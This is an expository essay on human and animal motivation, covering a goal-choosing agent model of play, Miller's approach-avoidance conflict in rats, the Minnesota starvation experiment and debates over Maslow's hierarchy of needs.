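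Suppose the mountaineer chose the summit in the same way, because trying to reach it would give her a day of hard climbing. She could scramble over boulders at the foot of the mountain instead, but she would have no route to plan and no reason to carry on when she was tired. The value equation has difficulty describing her. In that equation, value passes only from later states to earlier ones, so a climb that is almost over cannot make the summit worthwhile. This implies that she should hardly mind turning back three steps from the top, when there is hardly any climbing left to enjoy, but she would probably mind a great deal. To describe this, we have to give the summit a reward of its own for the day, which it did not have before she chose it and may lose soon after she gets down.

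On this description, the summit is a final end that she has for only an afternoon. If we count the summit among her ends, this is a problem for the claim that final ends are stable, but it isn't if we count only whatever led her to choose the summit.

### An agent that picks its own goals

Molinaro and Collins (2023) point out in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that theories of learning often take an agent's goals as given. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a model in which the agent chooses its goals. Reaching the chosen goal gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0. The agent pursues that goal as efficiently as it can until it chooses another.

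The agent needs a rule for choosing. If it chose the goal with the highest value, it would keep going back to the nearest thing it knew how to reach. Gershman's agent instead looks for pleasant surprises. It chooses the goal with the highest expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of all the prediction errors it can expect while pursuing that goal:

U = error₀ + γ × error₁ + γ² × error₂ + …

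Let E be the agent's current estimate of a state's value, to keep it separate from V, the value that pursuing the goal would actually bring. Each error is r(now) + γE(next) − E(now). When we add the errors up, the estimate for every later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the discounted rewards, which add up to V, and the very first estimate are left:

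U = V − E

This holds only if the estimates stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose the agent has mastered one goal, with a value of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.8, and a new goal has a value of 0.6 but an estimate of only 0.2. An agent that maximised value would choose the mastered goal. Gershman's agent gives the mastered goal a score of 0 and the new one a score of 0.4, so it chooses the new one. If each attempt corrects the estimate by half the error, the new goal's score falls to 0.2, then to 0.1, and before long the agent moves on. An overrated goal, with a value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.7, would score −0.2, and the agent would avoid it.

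People sometimes return to what they already do well, so Gershman also describes a mixed rule, αV + (1 − α)U, with α between 0 and 1. When α is 0.5, the new goal still scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4. When α is above two thirds, the agent returns to the mastered goal. The mixed rule is more realistic but harder to refute, unless somebody measures a person's α in one set of choices and uses it to predict that person's choices in another.

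It is also unclear how the agent can know that the new goal is worth 0.6 while its own estimate is 0.2. An agent that foresaw the surprise could correct its estimate. Perhaps it has learned that unfamiliar goals of a certain kind tend to turn out better than they look, without knowing how to reach this one. Gershman says the agent must anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, but he has not yet turned the framework into a practical algorithm.

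In Gershman's model, as in the options framework from the delivery game, an agent selects something to do and then works out how to do it. But options all serve one reward function, while in Gershman's model the choice of goal determines what counts as reward. He contrasts an animal choosing where to forage, as a way of getting food it already wants, with a person deciding to have a baby, which may change what that person finds rewarding.

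### Is fun the real end?

A defender of the hierarchy view can reply that the harder path is a means to something else, such as fun. The child jumps for the sake of fun and needs a pencil to jump for, so means still serve an end. Others might replace fun with learning or progress. *Playfulness and the meaningful life*, for example, describes players as drawn to errors that are challenging but manageable at their skill level. Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, suggest that adopting a goal is immediately rewarding because it gives a person information about what to do and how to act.

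People rarely think about having fun while they play. A chess player thinks about which move is stronger, and a mountaineer who kept checking whether she was enjoying herself would probably enjoy herself less. This does not refute the defender, because a visitor walking to a bus stop need not be thinking about the conference either. But the two cases differ when the immediate aim no longer serves the further one. A visitor who hears that no buses are running will give up on the bus stop at once. A chess player who notices that a losing move would be more amusing will usually still play the stronger one. Fun seems to influence which game people start and when they stop more than what they do in between.

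The reply's predictions depend on what the defender puts at the top of the hierarchy. If "fun" just means whatever players want, the reply predicts nothing. Progress is a better candidate because an experimenter can measure it independently of what players want. If players want progress, they should prefer tasks at which they are improving and lose interest in those they have mastered. Gershman cites several experiments in which people preferred tasks that led to improvement, including one with four-year-olds.

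The spiral is harder to explain by progress. Gershman suggests that children find out how good they are at jumping for a pencil or following a spiral by doing it. Chu and Schulz doubt that learning explains this sort of play, because children often make a task harder in ways that involve skills they already have. A five-year-old presumably knows how to walk along a line, and has even less to learn from it the fifth time. But nobody measured what the children expected or learned, so the experiments cannot show whether learning explains their play.

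A liking for difficulty does not explain the results well either. As Chu and Schulz observe, few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for the pleasure of it. Perhaps children enjoy difficulty only when they choose it themselves, which would fit the need for autonomy that Deci and Ryan proposed. One could test this by requiring some children to follow the spiral, letting others discover it, and seeing who follows it again. Chu and Schulz also predict that children would run faster for 30 points in an invented currency than for a part needed to make a toy work, though they have not reported testing this. If they are right, children would be enjoying arbitrary rewards as well as arbitrary difficulties.

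Gershman's agent chooses every goal by the same rule, which is based on expected prediction error. The rule describes how the agent comes to want things, as the child wants the pencil on the vine. A defender of the hierarchy might argue that expected prediction error is therefore the single final end, but it does not follow from the rule that the agent wants prediction errors.

Gershman adds that one can always rewrite his model as a flat one by enlarging the state to include the agent's condition, such as its current goal. Holding a pencil as a favour and holding a pencil in a game then become two states, each with a fixed reward. This rewriting works for any pattern of goal choice, so it is not evidence that the agent's ends were stable all along. Treating drawing for fun and drawing for a certificate as separate activities saves the theory in the same way.

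The rewriting is just as much a problem for someone who thinks the children show that people change their ends, because both versions can produce the same jump for the same pencil. As in the delivery game, evidence would have to come from how people plan. Gershman keeps two levels because an agent with a settled goal has far fewer states to consider, but such an agent may stick with a bad goal, as people often do. An agent that planned over all the enlarged states would compare every goal again at each step, and would keep trying to get the pencil only while nothing else was worth more.

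## Rats pulled between food and shock: conflict over a single goal

The children who followed the spiral wanted the stickers and had no reason to fear them, but people and animals are often afraid of what they want. A rat that once got a shock while eating has a reason to return to the food and a reason to stay away. Rats in this position often go part of the way to the food and stop. If they weighed hunger and fear on a single scale, they should go all the way when hunger counted for more and keep away when fear did.

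### Three kinds of conflict

The psychologist Kurt Lewin thought of conflict as a balance between forces that pull a person towards some things and push them away from others. In *A Dynamic Theory of Personality* (1935), he distinguished three arrangements of these forces. Redd (1966), in *Hunger Cues Versus the Passage of Time*, gives an example of each. In an approach-approach conflict, a child wants both to see a film and to go swimming with friends. In an approach-avoidance conflict, a dog wants the steak on the table but fears punishment for going near it. In an avoidance-avoidance conflict, a child wants neither to go to school nor to spend the day in the dentist's chair.

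*Conflict*, an encyclopedia article by Murray, North and colleagues, reports that people and animals in experiments settle approach-approach conflicts quickly but waver for a long time in approach-avoidance conflicts. In avoidance-avoidance conflicts, they often freeze or keep the same distance from both alternatives. Hidden fears can also make a seemingly easy choice hard. For example, a man may be unable to choose between two attractive women because he is afraid of both.

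If people compare their options on one scale, it is not obvious why a tie between two desserts and a tie between two punishments should differ in how hard they are to break.

### A harness in an alley

The American psychologist Neal Miller came across the problem while testing one of Freud's ideas on rats. *Miller, Neal Elgar*, a biographical article, describes how he trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food, then shocked them when they reached it. On later runs, they tended to go part of the way and stop. The stronger the shock had been, the farther from the food they stopped.

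In his 1944 explanation, Miller assumed that the tendencies to approach and to avoid a goal both grow stronger as the goal gets nearer, but that avoidance grows more steeply. Psychologists call the change in each tendency with distance its gradient. A stronger drive strengthens the corresponding tendency, so greater hunger strengthens approach and greater fear strengthens avoidance. When the two tendencies conflict, the animal follows the stronger one.

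Experimenters measured the gradients separately. Redd describes a 1938 experiment in which Bugelski and Miller gave rats shocks at one end of an alley, then put them down at different points with the shock off. The farther a rat was from that end, the longer it took to start running and the more slowly it ran. Brown (1948) put rats in a harness, briefly held them back at two different distances, and measured in grams how hard they pulled towards food or away from where they had been shocked. Murray and colleagues report that in such experiments the pull away from shock fell off more steeply with distance than the pull towards food, as Miller had assumed.

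Brown also varied the strength of the shock. A stronger shock made the rats pull harder, but it also made the avoidance gradient less steep. A change in drive can therefore alter a gradient's slope as well as its height.

### Where the tendencies cross

Suppose a rat d steps from the food has an approach tendency of strength 60 − 10d and an avoidance tendency of strength 100 − 30d. Neither can fall below zero. The table also includes a hungrier rat, whose approach tendency is 80 − 10d.

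| Steps from food | Avoidance | Approach | Approach minus avoidance | Approach when hungrier | Approach minus avoidance when hungrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | −40 | 80 | −20 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | −20 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 | +20 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | +20 | 50 | +40 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | +20 | 40 | +40 |

The first rat stops at the crossing point, two steps from the food, where both tendencies are 40. If it wanders a step closer, avoidance is stronger by 20 and the rat backs away. If it backs away too far, approach is stronger by 20 and it comes forward again. Murray and colleagues describe real rats also advancing and retreating around the crossing point, in a highly tentative way.

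The hungrier rat stops one step from the food, where both tendencies are 70. Its stronger desire has brought it closer but made the conflict worse. Reducing its fear would have worked better. If hunger stays at its original level and avoidance falls to 80 − 30d, the rat stops at the same point, but both tendencies are only 50. Similarly, someone who encourages a nervous speaker by stressing how much depends on the speech may be strengthening the speaker's desire to succeed when reducing the fear would help more.

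The same arithmetic explains why Lewin's other conflicts turn out as they do. Suppose the rat is three steps from each of two dishes of food, with no shock. Each dish pulls with a strength of 30. If the rat takes one step left, the left dish pulls with 40 and the right with only 20, so the rat keeps going left, which ends the conflict. Now suppose the rat is between two places where it has received a shock, two steps from each. Each place pushes it away with a strength of 40. If the rat takes one step left, the left place pushes with 70 and the right with 10, so the rat goes back to the middle and the conflict continues.

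A slightly tastier dish on the left would therefore settle the choice between the two dishes, but a similarly small bonus in the alley barely changes where the rat stops. Increasing the approach tendency from 60 − 10d to 62 − 10d moves the stopping point from 2 steps to 1.9. The rat reaches the food only when the approach tendency at the food is at least 100.

### Is avoidance always steeper?

If approach were steeper than avoidance, a rat closer to the food than the crossing point would run to the food, and a rat farther from it would run away. Miller's explanation of why animals stop half-way therefore depends on avoidance being steeper.

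Miller thought the avoidance gradient was steeper than the approach gradient because fear is learned and depends on the surroundings, whereas a rat is just as hungry wherever it goes. Two experiments that Redd summarises support this. Miller and Kraeling (1952) gave rats a conflict in one alley and tested them in others. In an identical alley, 23% went all the way to the food, compared with 37% in a moderately different alley and 70% in the most different one. Fear seems to have weakened more than the wish for food as the alley became less familiar. Miller and Murray (1952) found a steeper gradient in rats that were only afraid of pain than in rats pulling away from actual pain.

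But this explanation implies that the difference should disappear when the approach tendency is also learned. Murray and colleagues consider this a serious problem for the model, because both gradients should then be steep and perhaps parallel. They suggest that different learned motives may have different gradients. Guilt, for example, may depend less on the surroundings than fear does.

Hunger and fear may not be as separate as they are in the model, either, because making a rat hungrier may also frighten it. Redd put 36 rats in a conflict between food and shock in an alley, then kept some of them in their home cages, either fed or hungry. The rats kept hungry were quicker to start taking the food in the alley again. A second experiment with 52 rats found the same difference, and it made no difference whether the period lasted 24 or 48 hours. Redd concluded that the rats had learned to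 associate hunger with the shock, and that some of them lost this association by being hungry somewhere safe.

Drugs that reduce fear seemed to offer a way to change one tendency alone. Conger (1951) reported that alcohol weakened rats' avoidance. But Noblin (1966) found that after drinking alcohol, rats ran in whichever direction he had pointed them, whatever their training, so a rat that reached the food in that state had not resolved a conflict.

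The best-known human test used parachute jumpers. According to Ehrlich and Fasbender's *Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (2017), Epstein and Fenz (1965) found that as the jump drew closer, inexperienced jumpers' wish to avoid it rose more steeply than their wish to do it, while in experienced jumpers the wish to jump rose more. Distance here mostly meant time until the jump. The result counts against the idea that avoidance always rises more steeply, but it fits Miller's view that fear is learned, since people can presumably unlearn a learned fear.

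Later experiments found more modest signs of the same forces in hand movements. Boyd, Robinson and Fetterman (2011), in *Miller (1944) revisited*, ran three experiments with 291 people. Participants had to approach pleasant things or avoid unpleasant ones on trials where no direction was objectively correct. They moved a joystick more slowly when the conflict was between things to avoid than between things to approach. This agrees with Lewin's observations, although *Miller (1944) revisited* calls the first experiment's method inadequate and its support partial. Slower movement also doesn't show how steep either gradient is.

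In *Attracted by rewards*, people's movements bent strongly towards an object that signalled a gain, even when it was only a distraction. Objects that signalled a loss delayed the start of a movement but did not push its path away. Losing something in a laboratory game is much milder than an electric shock, so we may learn little about fear from this result. But it is a reason to doubt that avoidance is simply the reverse of approach.

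### Ghosts, wolves and tokens

Researchers now use computer games that offer rewards near a threat to study these conflicts in people. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, for example, still uses Miller's idea, modeling one player's movement around another as the difference between two gradients. The model predicts that the player will hover at the distance where the gradients cross.

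In *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans*, 191 people recruited online moved along a corridor towards a ghost, collecting up to five dots on the way. They collected 3.83 on average. They usually turned back when the ghost was still about 17% of the corridor's length away, but went closer if the last reward was large. Miller's model predicts this when the approach tendency increases. It also predicts that people would be more frightened at the closer point, but their movements alone cannot show whether they were.

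Howlett, Simmons and colleagues (2026), in *The diminishing returns of distance*, asked 40 adults to forage on a two-dimensional map with a wolf on it, choosing one of five actions at each turn. The researchers fitted models in which each choice depends on a single number, the action's subjective utility, which combines how rich the resources are with how far away the wolf is. The comparison favoured a model in which each extra step away from the wolf adds less utility than the one before. If the wolf reduced utility by 12/d, where d is its distance in steps, moving from one step away to two would add 6, and moving from five to six would add only 0.4. This avoidance gradient is a curve that gets steeper near the wolf.

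*Ketamine promotes strategic and efficient approach-avoidance conflict resolution* uses another game, developed by Bach and colleagues, in which researchers can calculate the best strategy for a player who cares only about the score. The player waits in a safe square until a token appears, and can then fetch it and return. If a predator attacks during the trip, the player doesn't get the token and loses from 0 to 5 others, a number announced beforehand. The chance of an attack in each fiftieth of a second that the player is away ranges from 2% to 6%, depending on the predator.

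Suppose a trip takes a fifth of a second, which is ten such intervals, and three tokens are at stake. The chance of getting past the timid predator is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817, so the trip is worth 0.817 − 3 × 0.183 = 0.268 tokens on average. With the fiercest predator, that chance falls to 0.94¹⁰, or 0.539, and the trip is worth 0.539 − 3 × 0.461 = −0.844 tokens. The player should therefore go when the predator is the timid one and stay when it is the fiercest.

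These games show that people can trade reward against danger in an orderly way, but they make the trade fairly easy. In the token game, the gain and the loss are both in tokens, so the experimenter has already put them on the same scale. In the corridor, stopping part of the way along makes sense because a player who turns back early keeps the dots already collected, whereas Miller's rats got nothing for going half-way. A good fit to a single utility is therefore weaker evidence about hunger and fear than about scoring points.

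*Context-dependent feature modulation shapes human decision policies in approach–avoidance conflicts* raises a further question about such models. People adapting to a more threatening environment may combine everything into an overall value that comes out differently, or they may change how much they rely on particular features of the choice. If the same danger counted for more merely because other things nearby were dangerous, that would be evidence against constant weights.

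### Two evaluations or one

The American psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued in 1994 that people evaluate what is good and what is bad about a thing by partly separate processes. Bad news about a friend can make someone like the friend less and distrust them more, but one evaluation can also change without the other, or both can increase together. On this view, people combine the two mainly when they have to act, because a body can usually go in only one direction at a time.

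A questionnaire that runs from "very bad" to "very good" hides the difference. Someone who has no feelings about a new job and someone who is both thrilled and terrified by it may each tick the middle. The second person is ambivalent. To detect this, researchers ask two questions, one about how positive the person feels when considering only the good aspects (P) and one about how negative they feel when considering only the bad ones (N). A common formula then gives

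ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

If P and N are both 4, ambivalence is 4, and if both are 1, it is 1. If P is 4 and N is 1, it is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Ambivalence is high when both evaluations are strong and similar in strength, and Miller's hungrier rat is in the same situation.

Researchers can also ask people how torn or mixed they feel. This felt ambivalence tends to correlate only moderately with the formula's results. A person may hold strong opinions on both sides without thinking about both at once, or may not mind the contradiction until they have to decide.

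Asking about the good and bad aspects separately may encourage people to treat them separately, much as laddering interviews encourage people to produce ladders, so evidence that doesn't depend on questions is useful. In *Overcoming Automatic Behavioral Tendencies in Approach‐Avoidance Conflict Decisions*, participants had only one available action on some trials. On those trials, they were slower when they had to approach a signal of threat than when the action matched their natural tendency. They had no options to compare, so the delay cannot have come from a difficult comparison. The threat seems to have interfered with the movement itself.

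An older rat study points the same way, although Redd counts it in favour of Miller's model. Martin and colleagues (1963) found that rats in a conflict pulled harder and harder towards the food until they reached the crossing point, and more weakly if the experimenters forced them beyond it. If the pull were just approach minus avoidance, it should have been zero at the crossing point. The researchers may have placed that point too close to the food, but the two tendencies do not appear to have simply cancelled out.

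### Goals that get in each other's way

Two goals can also conflict when neither is frightening. Robert Emmons and Laura King (1988) asked people to list their personal strivings, the things they typically try to do, and to judge whether success in each would help or harm the others. People whose strivings conflicted more tended to report more distress and physical complaints. They were also less likely to act on the conflicting strivings and spent more time thinking about them.

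Gray and colleagues later found in a meta-analysis that people with more conflict among their goals tended to have lower well-being and more distress. These are correlations, so distress may be making people see more conflict. A tired and anxious parent may judge that work harms family life when a more cheerful one with the same schedule would not.

Many such conflicts are also about means. A woman who wants to finish a book and see more of her children may easily rank the two goals but lack the time for both. An extra day off each week would end her conflict without changing what she wants. This is consistent with the hierarchy view, which doesn't imply that people have enough time to pursue all their goals.

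The rumination is harder to explain. If two courses of action come out almost equal on one scale, it hardly matters which a person takes, and few people ruminate over two equally good brands of soap. One explanation is that the stakes are large and the person isn't sure which option is better, so more thought might help. Another is that giving up either option means a loss that the other doesn't make up for, so the person would go on minding the loss even after choosing correctly. If uncertainty were the only cause, the rumination should stop once people had better information about what each option would bring.

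### The same food from a different distance

Wavering is not in itself evidence against a single scale of value. Miller's rat prefers to go forward when it is three steps from the food and to go back when it is one step away. It could go back and forth a hundred times without changing its preference at either place. On this reading, the rat has a single net value that depends on where it is standing, and the same description fits the behaviour of the people in the wolf and ghost games.

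But the value equation from the first section cannot produce this behaviour, because the food and the shock are in the same place and the equation discounts both equally. Suppose the food is worth 1, the shock is worth −2, and γ is 0.9. Going to the food is then worth (1 − 2) × 0.9³ = −0.729 from three steps away and −0.9 from one step away, so the rat should never set out. If the shock were worth only −0.5, the value would be positive at every distance and the rat should go all the way. Either way, it should not stop in the middle, where it gets no food and is less safe than where it started.

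The rat will set out and then turn back only if its fear fades faster with distance than its desire does. Suppose the food is worth 1 and the shock −2, and each step away multiplies the food's value by 0.9 and the shock's by 0.5. Going to the food is then worth 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 from two steps away, but 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 from one step away. The meal and the shock are the same as before, but the rat now weighs them differently. Someone who thinks the rat weighs both on one scale can treat each position as a different choice, though the more freely they do so, the less their claim predicts. They have a better reply if the rat sees or smells something on the way that makes the shock seem more likely, because consistent weighing could give a different answer once the rat has new information.

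Two separate evaluations do not rule out a single scale either. A shopkeeper can record income and costs in different books and still calculate the profit, provided both are in the same currency. Similarly, a single scale requires the rate of exchange between hunger and fear to stay the same. Miller's own model already needs more than the net value, because both rats in the table stop where it is zero, but one is under much more strain than the other.

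An experimenter could measure the rate of exchange by finding how much extra food makes up for a given shock, once when the animal chooses between two alleys from a distance and again when it is close to the food. With people, one could ask novice parachutists how much they would need to be paid to jump, a week beforehand and again at the aircraft door. If novices asked for much more at the door without having learned anything new about the risk, that kind of patterned reversal would count against a single scale. Epstein and Fenz's results suggest that many novices would ask for much more, and that experienced jumpers might ask for less.

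## Starving volunteers and Maslow's order of needs

Miller's rats weighed hunger against fear differently at different distances from the food. The balance also depends on how hungry an animal or a person is. A starving man may give up almost anything for a meal that a well-fed one would leave on the plate. The American psychologist Abraham Maslow thought such changes follow an order in which more basic needs come first. If he was right, people may settle conflicts between their ends more consistently than their changing choices suggest. But someone with no fixed ranking of needs could behave in much the same way.

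### Half a year of hunger

In November 1944, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota began an experiment on prolonged hunger. The Allies expected to find millions of starving people in Europe and did not know how best to feed them. The recruiting pamphlet carried the question "Will You Starve That They Be Better Fed?" According to RedOrbit's *The Hunger Experiment*, more than 100 conscientious objectors volunteered. The researchers chose 36 who were healthy, got on well with others and were interested in relief work.

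For 12 weeks the men ate a normal diet, which SciBabe's *Daily MOS* puts at about 3,200 calories a day. For the next 24 weeks they ate 1,600 to 1,800 calories a day, as *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* reports, and lost about a quarter of their weight. The researchers then gradually increased their food.

Food crowded out the men's other interests. One participant, quoted on the blog Suesspicious Minds, recalled that at the cinema the love scenes did not particularly interest him, but "you noticed every time they ate and what they ate". *Tailoring nutrition therapy to illness and recovery* mentions that the men lost interest in sex. The group had been cheerful and good-humoured at first, but according to *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation*, the humour faded and the men spent more time alone, saying other people had become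 "too tiring". In most cases these changes went away after the men began eating properly.

Their weakness could explain some of this. Seeing friends takes effort, so an exhausted man may avoid them even if he values them as much as ever. *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005) lists fatigue, apathy and extreme weakness among the effects of the diet. The recollection about films is better evidence that what the men wanted had changed, since watching a kiss takes no more effort than watching a dinner.

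Hunger seems to have controlled the men's thoughts more completely than their behavior, since they did not put all their effort into getting food. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* reports that some went on impulsive spending sprees or took dangerous risks, and that they smoked more. Smoking may have dulled their hunger, but spending sprees on anything except food are harder to explain. Some men cheated. One secretly bought milkshakes and ice cream in town, and when Keys confronted him, he broke down and threatened to kill Keys. Keys stopped letting anyone go out alone, and the team eventually disqualified four of the 36. The others mostly went on starving for six months, for the benefit of people they had never met.

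### What Maslow claimed

Maslow had described almost this state of mind in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), before the experiment began. He wrote that a dangerously hungry man thinks and dreams only of food, and imagines Utopia as a place with plenty of it. Maslow ranked five sets of basic needs: physiological needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem and finally self-actualization, which means becoming everything one is capable of becoming. He called one need "prepotent" over another if a person deprived of both would want the first more. He argued that once people have satisfied a need fairly well, it stops motivating them and the next one emerges.

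Maslow based his order of needs mainly on clinical experience and offered it as a framework for research rather than an established result. He also warned against generalizing about human motives from emergencies, a mistake he blamed partly on psychologists' reliance on studies of rats.

Many people know the theory as a pyramid, which Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, call the most famous symbol in management studies. Maslow's 1943 paper has no pyramid in it, and the order it describes is much looser than a pyramid suggests. To illustrate the idea that people have all five needs at once, in different degrees, he made up figures for an average citizen, who might have satisfied 85% of their physiological needs, 70% of their need for safety, 50% for love, 40% for esteem and 10% for self-actualization. He also thought that new needs emerge slowly. When someone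 has satisfied 10% of a more basic need, the next may not show at all, and at 25% it may have emerged by only 5%.

Maslow listed several exceptions to the order. Some people are so creative that they go on creating when their basic needs are unmet. Others, after long unemployment, may lose their higher ambitions for good and be content with enough to eat. People who have never gone hungry may undervalue food. A man may give up his job to keep his self-respect, starve for six months, and then take the job back even though he loses his self-respect by doing so. Others seem to put esteem before love, but Maslow thought that most of them were trying to look strong and confident so that somebody would love them.

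### What comes first and what it is for

The order in which needs take priority can differ from the order in which they serve one another. Maslow puts love before esteem in priority, but some people seek esteem in order to be loved, so their "higher" need is a means to a "lower" one.

Maslow wrote that the basic needs are apparently "the only ends in themselves". On his account, food and friendship are both final ends, and people don't want either for the sake of the other. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes his hierarchy as the order in which people have to satisfy their motives.

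Maslow's pyramid makes more sense as an order of priority than as a chain of purposes, in which people want food for the sake of safety and safety for the sake of friendship. Suppose a woman shipwrecked on a remote island realises that she will never see another person. If she wanted food only as a means to eventual friendship, she would stop fishing. Reversing the chain fails too, because if people wanted friends only for the sake of food, they would lose interest in their friends when the larder was full, which is when Maslow expected them to want company most. Neither result follows from an order of priority. The castaway goes on fishing because she is hungry, and she may be lonely as well.

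Food can be a necessary condition of friendship without friendship being the reason for eating. The misreading is easy to make because nobody can enjoy a friendship without eating, and the word "need" adds to the confusion. *Winter is coming*, a paper on how laypeople think about needs, gives the general form "*S* needs *x* in order to Φ", where Φ stands for a goal. The castaway does need food in order to live, whatever she has in mind when she eats.

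### Three ways for food to come first

Even as a claim about priority, "food comes before company" can mean at least three things. The strictest is a lexicographic order, named after the way dictionaries sort words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Someone who ranked food above company this way would always take the option with more food and would consider company only to break a tie. Even when well fed, they would leave a friend's wedding to get slightly more food. Such an order is consistent, although it may be impossible to describe with a utility function.

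Maslow cannot have meant that, because he thought a satisfied need no longer motivates. His view is closer to a threshold level of food, below which a person puts food first and above which they turn to company. His remarks about needs emerging gradually suggest he would not have made the threshold sharp.

The remaining possibility is that people weigh food and company on one scale, but that each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

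u = ln(food) + ln(company)

Here u is the total worth of the person's situation, and ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as its input grows. A person with 1 unit of food and 10 of company gains ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 from another unit of food, but ln 11 − ln 10 = 0.10 from another unit of company. With 10 units of food and 1 of company, the gains are reversed. The person seems to put food first in one situation and company first in the other, yet the formula gives food and company equal weight in both.

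The table shows what someone would choose if offered one more unit of either. The threshold is 5 units of food.

| Food | Company | Lexicographic order | Threshold | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Food | Food | Food (0.69 against 0.10) |
| 10 | 1 | Food | Company | Company (0.69 against 0.10) |
| 4 | 1 | Food | Food | Company (0.69 against 0.22) |

The Minnesota volunteers were in something like the first situation, where all three models predict the same choice. To tell a threshold from diminishing returns, an experimenter would need people who were moderately hungry and very lonely.

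One could also offer people company in exchange for food. If food has absolute priority, no amount of company makes up for losing any food below the threshold. With diminishing returns, a person who loses half their food is as well off as before if their company doubles. But the amount of company needed rises steeply near starvation. Someone left with a hundredth of their food would need a hundred times the company, which an observer would find hard to tell from an absolute priority.

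The formula does not reproduce Maslow's central case, though. He said that a person who lacked everything would most probably want food more than anything else. Under the formula, someone with 1 unit of food and 1 of company would gain 0.69 from another unit of either. Counting food double would raise its gain to 1.39, but this brings back part of the ranking as a weight. It also raises the problem of units, because to test whether people deprived of both food and love want food more, we would have to know how much loneliness is as severe as a day without food. Maslow's percentages depend on such a comparison, but he did not explain how to make it.

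There is some independent evidence for diminishing returns. *Wealth and happiness across the world* (Diener et al., 2010) found that well-being rises linearly with the logarithm of income. The difference between $1,000 and $2,000 a year therefore goes with about the same difference in well-being as the difference between $10,000 and $20,000. The study compared different people, and income predicted how they judged their lives much better than how they felt. The finding also concerns money, and companionship may follow a different curve.

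### Do people meet their needs in order?

In *Maslow Reconsidered* (1976), Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed the research on two of Maslow's predictions. The first is that deprivation makes a need dominant, so people should care most about the needs they have satisfied least. Studies that compared people at a single time gave no clear support for this, except for self-actualization. The second is that satisfying one need activates the next, but studies that followed people over time did not show this.

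Much of this research used questionnaires about work, and presumably few respondents were starving, so it could not show what happens at the bottom of the order, where the claim is most plausible. The results count more against the idea that ordinary, well-fed people climb from love to esteem and then to self-actualization. Clayton Alderfer's 1972 revision, which *When the Going Gets Challenging* summarises, reduced the five needs to existence, relatedness and growth. It allowed several needs to be active at once and people to move back down. These changes make the theory more realistic, but it also rules out much less.

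Louis Tay and Ed Diener used survey data from 123 countries in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), so they could include much poorer people. They found that meeting basic needs was most closely related to how people judged their lives, while meeting needs for social contact and respect was most closely related to positive feelings. People met their social and psychological needs in a fairly similar order across countries, but whether they had met their basic and safety needs depended heavily on where they lived.

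Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", because the needs Maslow proposed are linked to happiness all over the world. But he added that people can report good relationships and self-actualization without having fully met their needs for food and safety. This supports Maslow's list of needs more than the order he put them in. It also fits his 1943 paper better than it fits the pyramid, since Maslow expected most people to have partly satisfied all their needs at once.

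Tay and Diener also found that the benefit of meeting one need was largely independent of whether the others were met. This counts against a threshold, under which company would add little until a person had enough to eat. It fits the logarithmic formula, in which going from 1 unit of company to 2 adds 0.69 regardless of how much food there is. But the survey measured how people were doing, not which need they would act on next. A hungry person may be happier among friends and still leave them to look for food.

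### Parenthood at the top

Douglas Kenrick, Vladas Griskevicius, Steven Neuberg and Mark Schaller proposed a larger change in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010). They considered the evolutionary functions of needs, and replaced self-actualization at the top of the pyramid with finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They also drew the levels as overlapping, because earlier motives can become active again when circumstances make them relevant.

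Christopher Peterson and Nansook Park questioned their removal of self-actualization. Selin Kesebir, Jesse Graham and Shigehiro Oishi argued that a theory of human needs should centre on humans rather than animals, as Maslow had insisted. Sonja Lyubomirsky and Julia Boehm questioned the addition of parenthood, since having children does not reliably make people happier.

Parenthood at the top can also be misread in the same way as the original pyramid. Eating may have evolved because it helped our ancestors to have children, but a person who has decided against children still gets hungry. An evolutionary function explains why a motive exists, and it need not be anything the person wants. Kenrick and his colleagues distinguished a motive's evolutionary function from its priority at a given moment, but a single triangle cannot show the difference.

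*Family Matters* (Ahra Ko and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, changed the emphasis again. Across 27 societies, people generally rated caring for family and keeping a partner as more important than finding a mate. The ratings show what people consider important, but a parent who puts family first may never have had to choose between caring for a child and eating.

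### People who refuse food

Some people do face such choices, and they do not always put food first. During the Second World War, an American conscientious objector in a federal prison refused food for more than four months, while the authorities kept him alive through a drip. In 1942, Jewish doctors imprisoned in the Warsaw Ghetto, where the official ration was about 180 calories a day, began a scientific study of the starvation around them. Parents in famines have given their food to their children. If "food comes first" is a rule about what people do, any one of these cases refutes it.

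Maslow replied that people who had never been hungry would probably undervalue food, and would change their minds after going without it for a long time, like the man who took back his job. This may explain why some hunger strikes collapse, but it doesn't explain as well why others continue for months, because by then the strikers know what hunger is like. He also suggested that people whose needs were well satisfied early on, especially in their first two years, can tolerate deprivation better later. That could explain how a martyr endures hunger, but not why the martyr thinks the cause is worth it.

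Maslow's most general reply was that the order concerns what people want, and that people do not always act on what they want most. Used freely, this reply would prevent any behaviour from counting against the theory. But the Minnesota volunteers support it to some extent, since most of them kept to a diet that left them thinking about little except food. Similarly, a hunger strike moves onlookers because they assume that the striker badly wants to eat. To test the reply, researchers would need a measure of wanting that doesn't depend on what people finally do, such as which scenes they notice in a film.

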